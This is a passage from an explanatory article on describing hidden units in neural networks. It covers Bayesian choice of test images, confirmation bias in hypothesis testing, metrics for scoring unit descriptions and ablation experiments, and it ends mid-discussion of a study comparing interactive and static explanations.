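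"Dog faces OR wheels" may then be an accurate description of the unit, but the network may distinguish the two by combining several units. Suppose that unit A gives 6 for both dog faces and wheels, while unit B gives 6 for dog faces and 0 for wheels. The difference A − B is 0 for dog faces and 6 for wheels, so a later layer can detect wheels by subtracting B from A. A weighted combination like this, also called a direction in activation space, is also a unit, so the user can ask the same questions about it as about a neuron.

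A concept activation vector is one way to find such a direction, if the user collects photographs of wheels and includes dogs among the counterexamples. A sparse autoencoder finds many candidate directions at once without examples of a concept, but someone has to train it first, which takes substantial computing power according to *ConceptTracer*.

The user can also study a whole layer and ask which images produce similar activations in it. Bäuerle and colleagues record the activations of all the layer's units for each image, divide each unit's values by its largest absolute value so that no unit dominates, and group the images by similarity. They call each group a neural activation pattern. A pattern has no single activation to raise or lower, so the user has to choose a measure, such as distance from the group's centre, before testing an edit. Two groups may also show the same concept.

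The evidence supports switching to features or patterns when a unit has two confirmed concepts, but it is too weak to make them the usual starting point. Explanations of single neurons can't capture a concept spread over several of them, as Mu and Andreas acknowledge. However, the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues suggests that individual channels are a sensible place to begin in a network like AlexNet. Van der Ben and colleagues also found unstable description scores for sparse-autoencoder features, which is discouraging. None of these studies had people question both the units and the features of one network and compared how accurately people described each.

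A user who switches to a direction should also look at the top images for several random directions in the same layer, because random directions can have clear themes too, as they did in BERT. If the random directions look as coherent as the chosen one, the chosen direction's theme is no reason to think that the network uses that direction.

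## Which question should come next, and when should the dialog stop?

When several candidate concepts remain, only some questions help the user choose between them. Suppose, for example, that a unit's top-activating images all show red fire engines, and that the saliency maps mark the body panels but not the wheels, ladders or lights. The user's three candidates are "red vehicles", "large flat red surfaces" and "emergency vehicles". A detector of any of these might rely on the panels, so each candidate starts with a probability of 1/3.

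### A worked dialog

Before each question, the user notes whether each candidate predicts that the unit will be active or silent. Tests can go wrong, for example because of a clumsy edit, so the user assumes that the result matches the true concept's prediction 90 percent of the time. After the test, the user applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's weight by 0.9 if it predicted the result and by 0.1 if it didn't. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the user can multiply by 9 and 1 instead.

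The user first tries another photograph of a red fire engine, and the unit is active. All three candidates predicted this, so the weights stay at 1:1:1.

Next, the user repaints the same engine white. The "emergency vehicles" hypothesis predicts that the unit will stay active, and the other two predict that it won't. The unit is inactive, so the weights become 9:9:1.

The third image is a red barn wall. Only "large flat red surfaces" predicts activity, and the unit is active:

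$$
(9\times 1):(9\times 9):(1\times 1)=9:81:1
$$

Dividing by the total of 91 gives probabilities of about 0.10 for "red vehicles", 0.89 for "large flat red surfaces" and 0.01 for "emergency vehicles". If the unit had not responded to the wall, the weights would have been 81:9:9, and "red vehicles" would have led with 0.82. The user would have learned something either way, because the candidates predicted different responses to the wall. They all predicted the same response to the second red fire engine, so its result couldn't favour any of them.

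### How much a question can teach

Expected information gain measures how much a question should reduce the user's uncertainty on average. In 1956, Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, introduced a measure of this kind, based on Claude Shannon's information theory. It expresses uncertainty about the concept $c$ as an entropy, $H=-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$, which is 1.58 bits for three equally likely candidates and 0 for certainty. For a question $q$ with possible results $r$, the expected gain is

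$$
\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H[p(c)]-\sum_r p(r\mid q)\,H[p(c\mid r,q)]=H[p(r\mid q)]-\sum_c p(c)\,H[p(r\mid c,q)]
$$

The second form is easier to use. It subtracts the uncertainty the result would have if the user already knew the concept from the uncertainty it has now. If every test is 90 percent reliable, the amount subtracted is always 0.47 bits, so the best question is the one whose two possible results are closest to equally likely.

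| Image | Red vehicles | Large flat red surfaces | Emergency vehicles | Gain at the start | Gain after the white engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another red fire engine | active | active | active | 0 | 0 |
| White ambulance | silent | silent | active | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Red barn wall | silent | active | silent | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Bowl of strawberries | silent | silent | silent | 0 | 0 |

The ambulance loses three quarters of its value once the white engine has made "emergency vehicles" unlikely, so the user should choose each question after seeing the last answer. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) say in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that this is usually more effective than fixing all the tests in advance. With only a few candidates, the user can skip the calculation and pick the image that divides the remaining probability most evenly.

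A question that splits the candidate concepts evenly is still of little use if its answer would be unclear whichever concept was right. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of 20 Questions about a famous person. Asking whether the person is European scores 0.80 bits, but asking whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal scores 0.01, because the answer would be uncertain even if the player knew who the person was. Similarly, a blurred photograph of a pinkish van would be a poor test of a unit, because the van might or might not count as a red vehicle.

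When Choudhury and colleagues had language models choose questions by expected information gain, the models' success rate in 20 Questions was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than when they were simply asked for questions. Some of this improvement probably came from another part of the system that kept an explicit list of candidates and removed any that contradicted earlier answers. Even a strong model such as GPT-4o often proposed candidates that earlier answers had ruled out. A user who tracks candidates from memory could make the same mistake.

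Choosing each question for its immediate expected gain can also be short-sighted. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that a question with little immediate gain may be necessary for a more informative one later. For example, a sham edit that repaints the engine in the same red has zero expected gain, because all three candidates predict that the unit will stay active. But if the unit becomes inactive, the editing tool is at fault and the result for the white engine is invalid.

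### What the calculation assumes

The probability of 0.89 depends on three assumptions. The first is that each test is 90 percent reliable. At 70 percent reliability, the same results give weights of 21:49:9, and the probability of "large flat red surfaces" falls to 0.62.

The calculation also treats errors in different tests as independent. Suppose the user repaints five fire engines white with the same tool and all five leave the unit silent. Multiplying the weights gives odds of 59,049 to 1 against "emergency vehicles". But if the tool leaves a flaw that silences the unit, all five results have the same cause and together provide little more evidence than one. Testing a real white ambulance would provide more evidence than repainting another fire engine.

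The assumption most likely to fail is that the true concept is among the candidates. A unit that responds to anything red would have given the same three results, and "large flat red surfaces" would still have reached 0.89. Testing the bowl of strawberries could reveal the mistake, but its expected gain is zero because, under all three candidates, the unit would not respond to it.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes a related problem. If the assumed model is wrong, information gain can favour tests that only appear informative. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a separate measure for finding experiments that would reveal a faulty model. Rainforth and colleagues concede that simpler rules of thumb can work better when people can't build an accurate model. For a hidden unit, it seems best to use information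 gain to choose between the listed concepts, and to reserve some questions for testing whether the list includes the right one.

### Wason's number experiment

Without such a method, people often ask for another example that fits their current guess, such as another fire engine. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. The students tried to discover it by writing down their own sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

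The rule was "increasing numbers". Many students thought of a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two", and tested it with sets like 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules. Six students were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried 8.0 sets on average before announcing, compared with 3.7 for the 22. For every set that agreed with their stated reasons, the six had tried 1.79 that conflicted with them, compared with 0.24 for the others. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no conflicting sets.

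The students chose their own tests, so the experiment doesn't prove that trying more conflicting sets would have helped the 22. But if they expected steps of two, no set that goes up by two could have shown them that their rule was too narrow. They needed a set that breaks their rule but fits the real one, such as 1, 7, 13. A set that breaks both rules, such as 6, 4, 2, would not have shown them this either.

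In *Failing to Falsify*, a replication with language models, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) note that 21 of Wason's students eventually found the rule. Six were right the first time, and the other 15 succeeded only after Wason told them an earlier answer was wrong. Nobody can tell a person studying a hidden unit that their answer is wrong, so the six are the better guide to what unaided users would achieve.

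Some students responded to a rejection by rewording the same rule. One proposed "a progression of adding two", then said the middle number was the mean of the other two, and then described equal steps in another way before giving up. A user might likewise replace "large flat red surfaces" with "broad scarlet panels" and think the description had improved. To avoid this, the user should look for an image on which the old and new descriptions lead to different predictions. If there isn't one, the user still has the same hypothesis.

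### When it makes sense to test expected positives

Wason chose a rule that was broader than the obvious guesses, so testing sets that fitted the guess was bound to fail. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that this habit, which they call the positive test strategy, is often reasonable. Looking at cases where you expect a "yes" is different from avoiding evidence that you are wrong. Which tests can refute a guess depends on how it relates to the truth. Suppose the unit does respond to large flat red surfaces:

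- "Red fire engines" is too narrow. Every red fire engine activates the unit, so only an image outside the guess, such as the barn wall, can refute it.
- "Anything red" is too broad. An expected positive can refute it, for instance a strawberry that leaves the unit silent, but an expected negative can't.
- "Vehicles" overlaps with the truth. Either a silent white van or an active barn wall can refute it.
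- No test can refute the correct guess, apart from errors in the test itself.

Users don't know which case they are in, but they can estimate how often the unit is active. Let $t$ be the share of images that activate the unit, and suppose that the guess picks out the same share. Klayman and Ha show that the chance $z^+$ of a surprise among expected positives and the chance $z^-$ among expected negatives are then related by

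$$
z^+=z^-\,\frac{1-t}{t}
$$

Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 images, and a guess about its concept picks out 100 images, half of them correctly. Testing a random image from those 100 (an expected positive) has a 50 percent chance of exposing the mistake. Testing one from the other 9,900 (an expected negative) has about a 0.5 percent chance, because the unit is active on only 50 of them. For a selective unit, testing random expected negatives is therefore mostly a waste of time.

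This depends on the guess being about the right size, and top-activating images can easily suggest one that is too small. Suppose the guess is "fire engine" and it covers only 10 of the 100 images that activate the unit. Expected positives will never expose the error, and random expected negatives will expose it only 0.9 percent of the time. A better test, based on Klayman and Ha's analysis, is to start from images known to activate the unit and check whether the guess covers them. Of the 100 active images, 90 are not fire engines, so one picked at random exposes the error 90 percent of the time.

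The user should test varied images that should activate the unit if the guess is right, to see if the guess is too broad, and sample widely from the images that do activate the unit, to see if it's too narrow. Near misses chosen by hand can cover cases that the dataset lacks.

Klayman and Ha also review a version of Wason's task in which the experimenters changed only the feedback. Instead of "yes" and "no", each set was either "DAX" (increasing) or "MED" (everything else). People tried even fewer sets that they expected to fail, but they looked for positive examples of both rules, and their success improved greatly. A user could borrow this by writing two descriptions, one of the images that activate the unit and one of similar images that don't, and testing both. (Language models can have the same bias towards expected positives. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a high share of such tests strongly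 predicted failure at similar games.)

### Safeguards against fooling oneself

Before running a test, the user should write down what each candidate predicts and what activation will count as "active". Otherwise it's easy to decide afterwards that an activation of 4 is high enough for a barn wall but too low for a strawberry. Wason's students wrote down a reason for each set of numbers, and most still announced a wrong rule. A reason such as "two added each time" describes only the favourite, whereas the user has to consider the rivals as well when writing a table of predictions.

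The list should also include "none of these". This option makes no definite prediction, so the user can give it a likelihood of 0.5 for either result. Suppose its probability starts at 10 percent and the three named candidates start at 30 percent each. After the tests with the fire engine, the white engine and the barn wall, the probability of "none of these" is 5 percent. If a bowl of strawberries then activates the unit, that probability rises to 20 percent, and if a crumpled red scarf does too, it rises to 56 percent. At that point the user should go back to the images and look for a new concept.

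Even with the option added, the calculation won't choose questions on which every named candidate predicts no response. Before the strawberries were tested, the expected gain from testing them was only 0.03 bits, compared with 0.23 bits for another flat red surface, such as a garage door. The user therefore has to schedule a few of these questions.

The user can also show the strongly activating images to someone who hasn't heard the hypothesis. If that person describes them as "shiny things" or "red things", the user has a new candidate. The user should include some random sets of images, because people sometimes find themes in those too, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did. A second person can also choose the tests. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when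 they also had to come up with them. This suggests handing the hypothesis to someone else, although the students worked on number rules, not images.

Before the first question, the user should set aside some images for testing the final description, perhaps 40 from across the unit's range of activations. The user should not look at them until the description is final, because any image that helped to shape the description will probably agree with it. If the test leads the user to revise the description, the new version needs to be tested on new images.

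### When to stop

Weld and Bansal's rule was to continue until the user is satisfied. The research agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which studies components of language models, follows a similar rule. It proposes three to five hypotheses and further experiments in each round, and stops when it declares a hypothesis final. Confidence alone is a poor reason to stop, because Wason's students had to feel "highly confident" before they announced a rule, and 22 of 28 first announcements were still wrong.

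There are several stricter rules, and each can fail in its own way:

- Stop when one candidate reaches a set probability, such as 0.95. A red garage door that activated the unit would raise "large flat red surfaces" from 0.89 to 0.99. The user would then stop, even if the true concept was "anything red".
- Stop when the leading candidate has not changed for several rounds and no new counterexamples have appeared. Ten red fire engines in a row would satisfy this rule.
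- Stop when no available question has much expected gain. This also happens when all the candidates agree and all of them are wrong.
- Stop after a fixed number of questions. This limits the cost and prevents the user from carrying on until a favourite wins, but it may end the dialog just before the decisive test.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) combines the second and fourth rules. For each hypothesis about a feature, its agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that shouldn't. The agent stops after a fixed budget, such as five rounds, or earlier if the top hypothesis is stable and no new counterexamples appear. Most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds, so many features may not need a long dialog. The matched texts make the second rule safer because they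 can reveal that a hypothesis is too broad or too narrow.

If several different hypotheses end with similar support, their agent labels the feature polysemantic. That is a sensible warning, but a tie can also mean the tests were too weak. "Red vehicles" and "large flat red surfaces" were tied at 9:9 after the white engine because the user had not yet tried an image that separated them.

A human user could reasonably allow 20 questions and stop early only if the leading candidate has correctly predicted at least five results that a serious rival got wrong, and the unit has stayed silent on at least two images where every candidate predicted silence. The user then runs the final test on the reserved images. If the 20 questions run out first, the user reports the remaining candidates or says that no concept fits.

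These numbers are a matter of judgment, and the risk of a serious mistake would justify larger ones. Under this rule, the fire-engine dialog would need at least five more questions, even though its leading candidate already has a probability of 0.89. The white engine and the barn wall count towards the first requirement, but the user has not yet tried the strawberries or anything like them.

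## How can the proposed concept be checked?

Suppose the dialog about the unit with the red fire engines ends with the description "large flat red surface". A user who reports this could be making any of three claims:

- The concept predicts the activation: the unit is active on images with large flat red surfaces and silent on the rest.
- The concept causes the activation: the unit responds to the red surface itself and not to something that tends to appear with it.
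- The unit matters to the network: its activation changes the output.

Ordinary photographs are enough to test whether the proposed concept predicts when the unit activates. Testing whether the concept causes the activation requires edited images, and testing how the unit affects the network's output requires changing the unit itself.

### Precision, recall and overlap

Say that the unit fires, meaning that its activation exceeds some cut-off, on 100 of 10,000 images. Let $A$ be the set of those 100 images and $C$ the set of images that fit a description. Four common scores compare the two sets, including the intersection over union (IoU) that ranked the logical formulas:

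$$
\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|},\quad
\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|},\quad
F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},\quad
\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}
$$

Precision is how often the unit fires when the concept is present. Recall is how often the concept is present when the unit fires.

| Description | Images covered | Of these, firing | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
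|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bus | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Large flat red surface | 110 | 88 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Anything red | 800 | 100 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Nearly every red bus activates the unit, but "red bus" misses 81 of the 100 images that activate it. "Anything red" covers all 100 but also covers 700 images that don't activate the unit. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so "large flat red surface" scores highest. IoU always ranks descriptions in the same order as F1.

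The user can estimate recall from a sample of firing images, and precision from a sample of images that fit the description, without labeling all 10,000 images. Small samples give rough estimates. With 20 firing images, a recall of 0.88 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to reject "red bus" but not to choose between two good descriptions.

Network Dissection applies IoU to pixels, as the search for logical formulas does, but it scores one concept at a time. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) marked the strongest 1 percent of positions for each unit and compared them with the regions where each of 1,825 concepts appeared. A second network, trained to segment images, marked those regions, so the photographs needed no human labels. The researchers applied this version to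 VGG-16, an image classifier trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09, although the network had been trained only with labels for scenes, such as runways and hangars.

The fixed cut-off keeps IoU scores low here too, so a score of 0.09 does not necessarily mean a poor match. The segmentation network also makes many mistakes, with a mean IoU of only 0.234 on objects. IoU is therefore more useful for comparing several concepts for one unit than for judging one concept on its own.

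### Sanity checks for the scores

Researchers have used many other scores, often without giving a reason for their choice. Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 of them into one framework, in which every score compares a list of activations with a list of concept labels for the same inputs. They then ran two sanity checks, each of which changes a concept's labels in a way that should lower a sound score. The missing labels test starts from the best or correct concept for a unit and deletes a random half of its labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until the concept covers twice as many inputs, which makes it too broad.

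The tests used neurons from vision and language models, along with simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed only if it dropped noticeably for more than 90 percent of neurons in every test. For some of the scores, the table lists the share of real neurons for which the score dropped.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fails |
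| Precision | 46% | 100% | fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | fails |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | fails |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | passes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | passes |

Only two other scores passed, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Recall ignores images on which the unit is silent, so labeling more images with a concept can't lower it. Most other failures occur because concepts are rare. In the worked example, a description that fits no image is 99 percent accurate, because the unit is silent on 99 percent of images. Balanced accuracy is meant to correct for this by averaging the share of firing images that the description covers and the share of silent images that it leaves out. But "anything red" wrongly covers 700 images, which are only 7 percent of the silent ones,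 so it scores 0.96, higher than "large flat red surface" at 0.94. The mean activation difference compares the unit's average activation on images that fit the description with its average on images that don't. If firing counts as 1 and silence as 0, the difference is higher for "red bus" (0.94) than for "large flat red surface" (0.80).

The same problem affects another result for the airplane unit. Bau and colleagues used a threshold on its activation to distinguish two airplane classes from the other 998 ImageNet classes, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent. If the unit were equally accurate on airplanes and on other images, and each class had the same number of photographs, it would produce about 84 false alarms for every airplane it detected. The unit is clearly related to airplanes, but a user who saw it fire above that threshold should not conclude that the photograph shows one.

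Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on neurons whose correct concept was known, such as class outputs. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct neuron-concept pairs above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, then cosine similarity at 0.87, F1 and IoU at 0.81, and recall at 0.67. Scores that use the full range of activations probably have an advantage because no single cut-off suits every neuron. But class outputs may be easier to describe than hidden units, so the ranking might not hold for hidden units.

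They also warn against relying only on generated images, as some of the sufficiency tests on counterfactual images do. Images generated from the prompt "red bus" can show that red buses activate the unit, but not how much else does, so a description that is too narrow may look perfect.

### Simulating a unit from its description

Precision and recall ignore how strongly a unit fires. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used a score that takes this into account. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, based on texts that activated it. A language model then used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token (a word or piece of a word). The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations $s_i$ and the real ones $a_i$:

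$$
\rho=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}
$$

If the real activations are 0, 0, 3 and 9 and the predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 10, the correlation is 0.94. The predictions missed one of the two tokens that activated the neuron, but the correlation is still high because that activation was weak. The same method works for images if a vision-language model makes the predictions.

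Correlation passed both sanity checks when the inputs were a fair sample. But the simulation scores for GPT-2 XL were calculated from ten texts per neuron to save computation, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated correlations from this kind of mixture, the score failed the extra labels test. The worked example shows why. "Anything red" fits every image that activates the unit, and a random image has only a 7 percent chance of being red without activating it, so about 70 percent of the time none of the five random images will reveal the mistake.

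Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested how reliable descriptions with high simulation scores were. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. A manual check found that more than 95 percent of these sentences were valid. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of texts for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description.

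The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, so the neurons did not fire on about a third of the cases that fitted their descriptions. Average recall was 0.50, so the descriptions missed half of the cases in which the neurons fired. The mean F1 was 0.56. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

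The descriptions still contained information about their neurons, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of 0. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, which is a strict test for descriptions based mostly on strong activations. A higher cut-off might have raised recall, though it would probably have lowered precision. Among the 300 neurons, all of which had high simulation scores, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. Simulation scores therefore didn't help find the best descriptions in this group, though they might be more useful across a wider range of scores.

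Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use simpler tasks to score descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. In detection, a language model reads a description and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. A description that names the right word but leaves out the necessary context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. The equivalent for images would be to ask whether a photograph activates the unit, and separately whether a highlighted region is responsible for the activation.

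### Labels tested on new photographs

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, collected new photographs to test every label. They studied 64 neurons in a late layer of ResNet50V2, a convolutional network that they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene. Their method, concept induction, starts with a set $P$ of images that strongly activate a neuron and a set $N$ of images that barely activate it. A logic program then searches about two million categories from Wikipedia, and combinations of them, for a concept that fits the images in $P$ but not those in $N$. It ranks each candidate $E$ by coverage:

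$$
\text{coverage}(E)=\frac{|\{p\in P:\ E\text{ fits }p\}|+|\{n\in N:\ E\text{ does not fit }n\}|}{|P\cup N|}
$$

The best concept for neuron 1 was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. The researchers searched Google Images for crosswalks and ran 186 of the results through the network. The neuron was active on 88.7 percent of them, compared with 28.9 percent of the photographs found with other labels. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80 percent of its photographs activated the neuron, and 20 neurons had labels that met this standard. In a final test on photographs they had set aside, 19 of the 20 responded significantly more strongly to photographs for their own label than to photographs for other labels.

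The new photographs showed that some concepts with high coverage were wrong. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, an earlier version of the study, "plank and casserole" had a coverage of 0.998, but only 3.75 percent of its photographs activated the neuron. Coverage is a form of accuracy, which fails both sanity checks. If $P$ contains 5 images and $N$ contains 995, a concept that fits none of them has a coverage of 0.995.

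The rule for confirming a label also has a weakness, because it ignores how often the neuron responds to other things. One neuron was active on 95.5 percent of photographs of central reservations (the strips that divide some roads) but also on 85.0 percent of other photographs. These figures probably count any activation above zero. The earlier version of the study gives the cut-off as 80 percent of a neuron's maximum, but that would be 8.72 for the crosswalk neuron, whose median activation on the reserved crosswalk photographs was only 4.13. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists the same percentages under a cut-off of zero. With a cut-off of 40 percent of the maximum, the central-reservation neuron fired on only 19.7 percent of other photographs, though it presumably also missed more central reservations.

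Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler call the share of other photographs that activate a neuron its error margin. For a neuron labelled "buffet", this was 12.4 percent at a cut-off of 20 percent of the maximum, and they conclude that at most about 12.4 percent of its detections would be wrong. This doesn't follow, because the answer depends on how common buffets are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet and that the neuron fires on all of them. It would also fire on about 1,225 of the other 9,900 images, so 92 percent of its detections would be wrong. (They also use "precision" and "recall" the other way round from the definitions above.)

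Requiring several neurons to be active together can reduce false alarms. One neuron labelled "skyscraper" was active on 99.4 percent of skyscrapers and 54.9 percent of other photographs. Three such neurons were active together on 95.4 percent of skyscrapers and 29.1 percent of other photographs.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and dataset. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these responded significantly more strongly to their own label. The replication comes from the same university group and uses the same rule, so it has the same weakness. One confirmed label was "broccoli and cheese", in a network trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and streets. The neuron was active on 94 percent of photographs for this label, but those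 photographs can't rule out that it responds to food in general.

Search results also need checking. For *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023), Dalal, Sarker and colleagues searched for "edifice", got photographs of a wristwatch with that name, and left them in the test.

### From prediction to cause

Even a high F1 on new photographs doesn't show that the concept causes the activation. If most of the large flat red surfaces in the dataset are glossy paintwork, the unit may respond to the gloss. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which announced the simulation method, similarly warns that high-scoring descriptions may do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text because they only describe a correlation.

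The necessity and sufficiency tests on edited images can separate the two, and the prediction errors are a good place to start. In the worked example, 22 images fit "large flat red surface" but do not activate the unit, and 12 activate it without fitting the description. If most of the 22 show matt surfaces, the user can make one of them glossy and see whether the unit activates.

### Switching units off

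Researchers can test whether a unit matters to the network by changing its activation and observing the output. Bau and colleagues set the output of selected units in the VGG-16 scene classifier to zero, without retraining the network. For each scene class, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much turning each one off reduced the network's accuracy on that class. They used training images for the ranking and separate images to measure the final results.

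The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table lists the effect of switching off different groups of units. The accuracy for ski resorts is measured on a two-way choice between ski resorts and all other scenes. Guessing is right 50 percent of the time on that choice, compared with 0.27 percent among all 365 classes.

| Units switched off | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all classes |
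|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for other classes. Switching off the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0 percent on average, while switching off the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

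This is strong evidence that the network relies mainly on a few units for each class. It is less direct evidence about the concepts, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their importance and looked at the labels afterwards. In a network that generates pictures of churches, they instead chose the 20 units that best matched "tree" and switched them off. As the label predicted, the area covered by trees fell, by 53.3 percent over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them.

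Setting an activation to zero may put the network in a state it never normally reaches, much as a black patch can make an image unlike any in the training data. Replacing the activation with its average is gentler. Bills and colleagues used this as the baseline for a second score, described in Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*. They measured how much the model's output changed when they replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, and compared that with the change from using the average. If the simulated activations preserve the output much better, the description captures something that the rest of the model uses. This score takes a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on the correlation instead.

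Another option is to replace a neuron's activation with the one it had on a different input. Huang and colleagues tested neurons whose descriptions mentioned years, using sentences such as "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes correctly. If a neuron carried the year to the output, giving it the activation it had for a different year should have changed the model's answer to match. They found little or no evidence of this for the descriptions they tested, even though these had high simulation scores. The test requires a single neuron to change the answer, so a neuron that affects the answer only in combination with many others would fail it.

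### Why a good match can matter little

A unit may match a concept closely and still have little effect on the output because other units detect the same thing. Suppose two units both detect crosswalks and each adds 4 to the score for "street", which leads "highway" by 6. Switching off one unit reduces the lead to 2 and leaves the output the same, but switching off both makes "highway" win by 2. A user who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

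Several units often match the same concept. In the replication by Sen Sarma and colleagues, six of the 64 neurons had the confirmed label "snowy mountain". In a network that generates kitchens, Bau and colleagues found a unit that matched parts of windows, but the network often drew windows while the unit was inactive. Information about a concept can also be spread across units whose descriptions don't match it. Huang and colleagues predicted concepts from weighted combinations of 16 neurons. Neurons whose descriptions resembled the concept reached an F1 of 0.73, and random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69.

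Later layers may also give a unit's activation a weight close to zero, in which case the unit has almost no effect on the output no matter how well it detects crosswalks.

A unit may matter only for certain outputs. Switching off the 20 most important units for ski resorts barely changed accuracy over all 365 classes, but the network could hardly recognise ski resorts any more. It is therefore better to predict which classes will suffer before switching off a unit, then test those classes separately, both with only that unit off and with other units that match the same concept off too.

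Units that match a concept more closely also tend to affect the output more. Bau and colleagues found that the units with the closest matches tended to be important for many classes, and that units important for one class or none matched less well. But there are exceptions in both directions. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a language model produce words about reputation, though no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. The user might learn nothing useful about what this feature does from its top-activating examples, but would from changing its activation and reading the output.

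## Do people learn more from dialogs than from static explanations?

People probably learn more from dialogs than from static explanations, at least about simple classifiers, but the evidence is limited. In the best-controlled experiment, people who chose their own questions about a classifier later predicted its outputs better than people who read a report containing all the answers. Other studies also found gains, but the people in the dialog often got more information or help, which could explain the result. These studies all tested explanations of a model's decisions, not of what a hidden unit responds to.

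### Choosing questions or reading a report

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, taught people how a classifier predicts income. The classifier was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that decided from attributes such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The experiment had three phases:

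1. Participants guessed the income of ten people without help, which measured their intuition.
2. They studied ten modified versions of these people. For each one, they made a guess, saw the classifier's output with explanations, and then predicted its output for a slightly changed version of the same person.
3. They went back to the original ten people and predicted the classifier's output for each, again without help.

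The two groups differed only in how they got the explanations in the second phase. The static group saw a report that answered every available question. The interactive group clicked on the questions they wanted to ask, and the answers appeared in a chat window. The seven types of question included which attributes mattered most, what would have to change to reverse the prediction, and what would happen if one attribute changed while the others stayed the same.

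The analysis covered 107 people, 54 in the static group and 53 in the interactive group. Their intuition was similar at the start, but in the last phase the interactive group did significantly better (Mann-Whitney U = 998, p = 0.004). This test compares each person in one group with each person in the other, so U can be converted into an effect size:

$$
1-\frac{998}{54\times 53}\approx 0.65
$$

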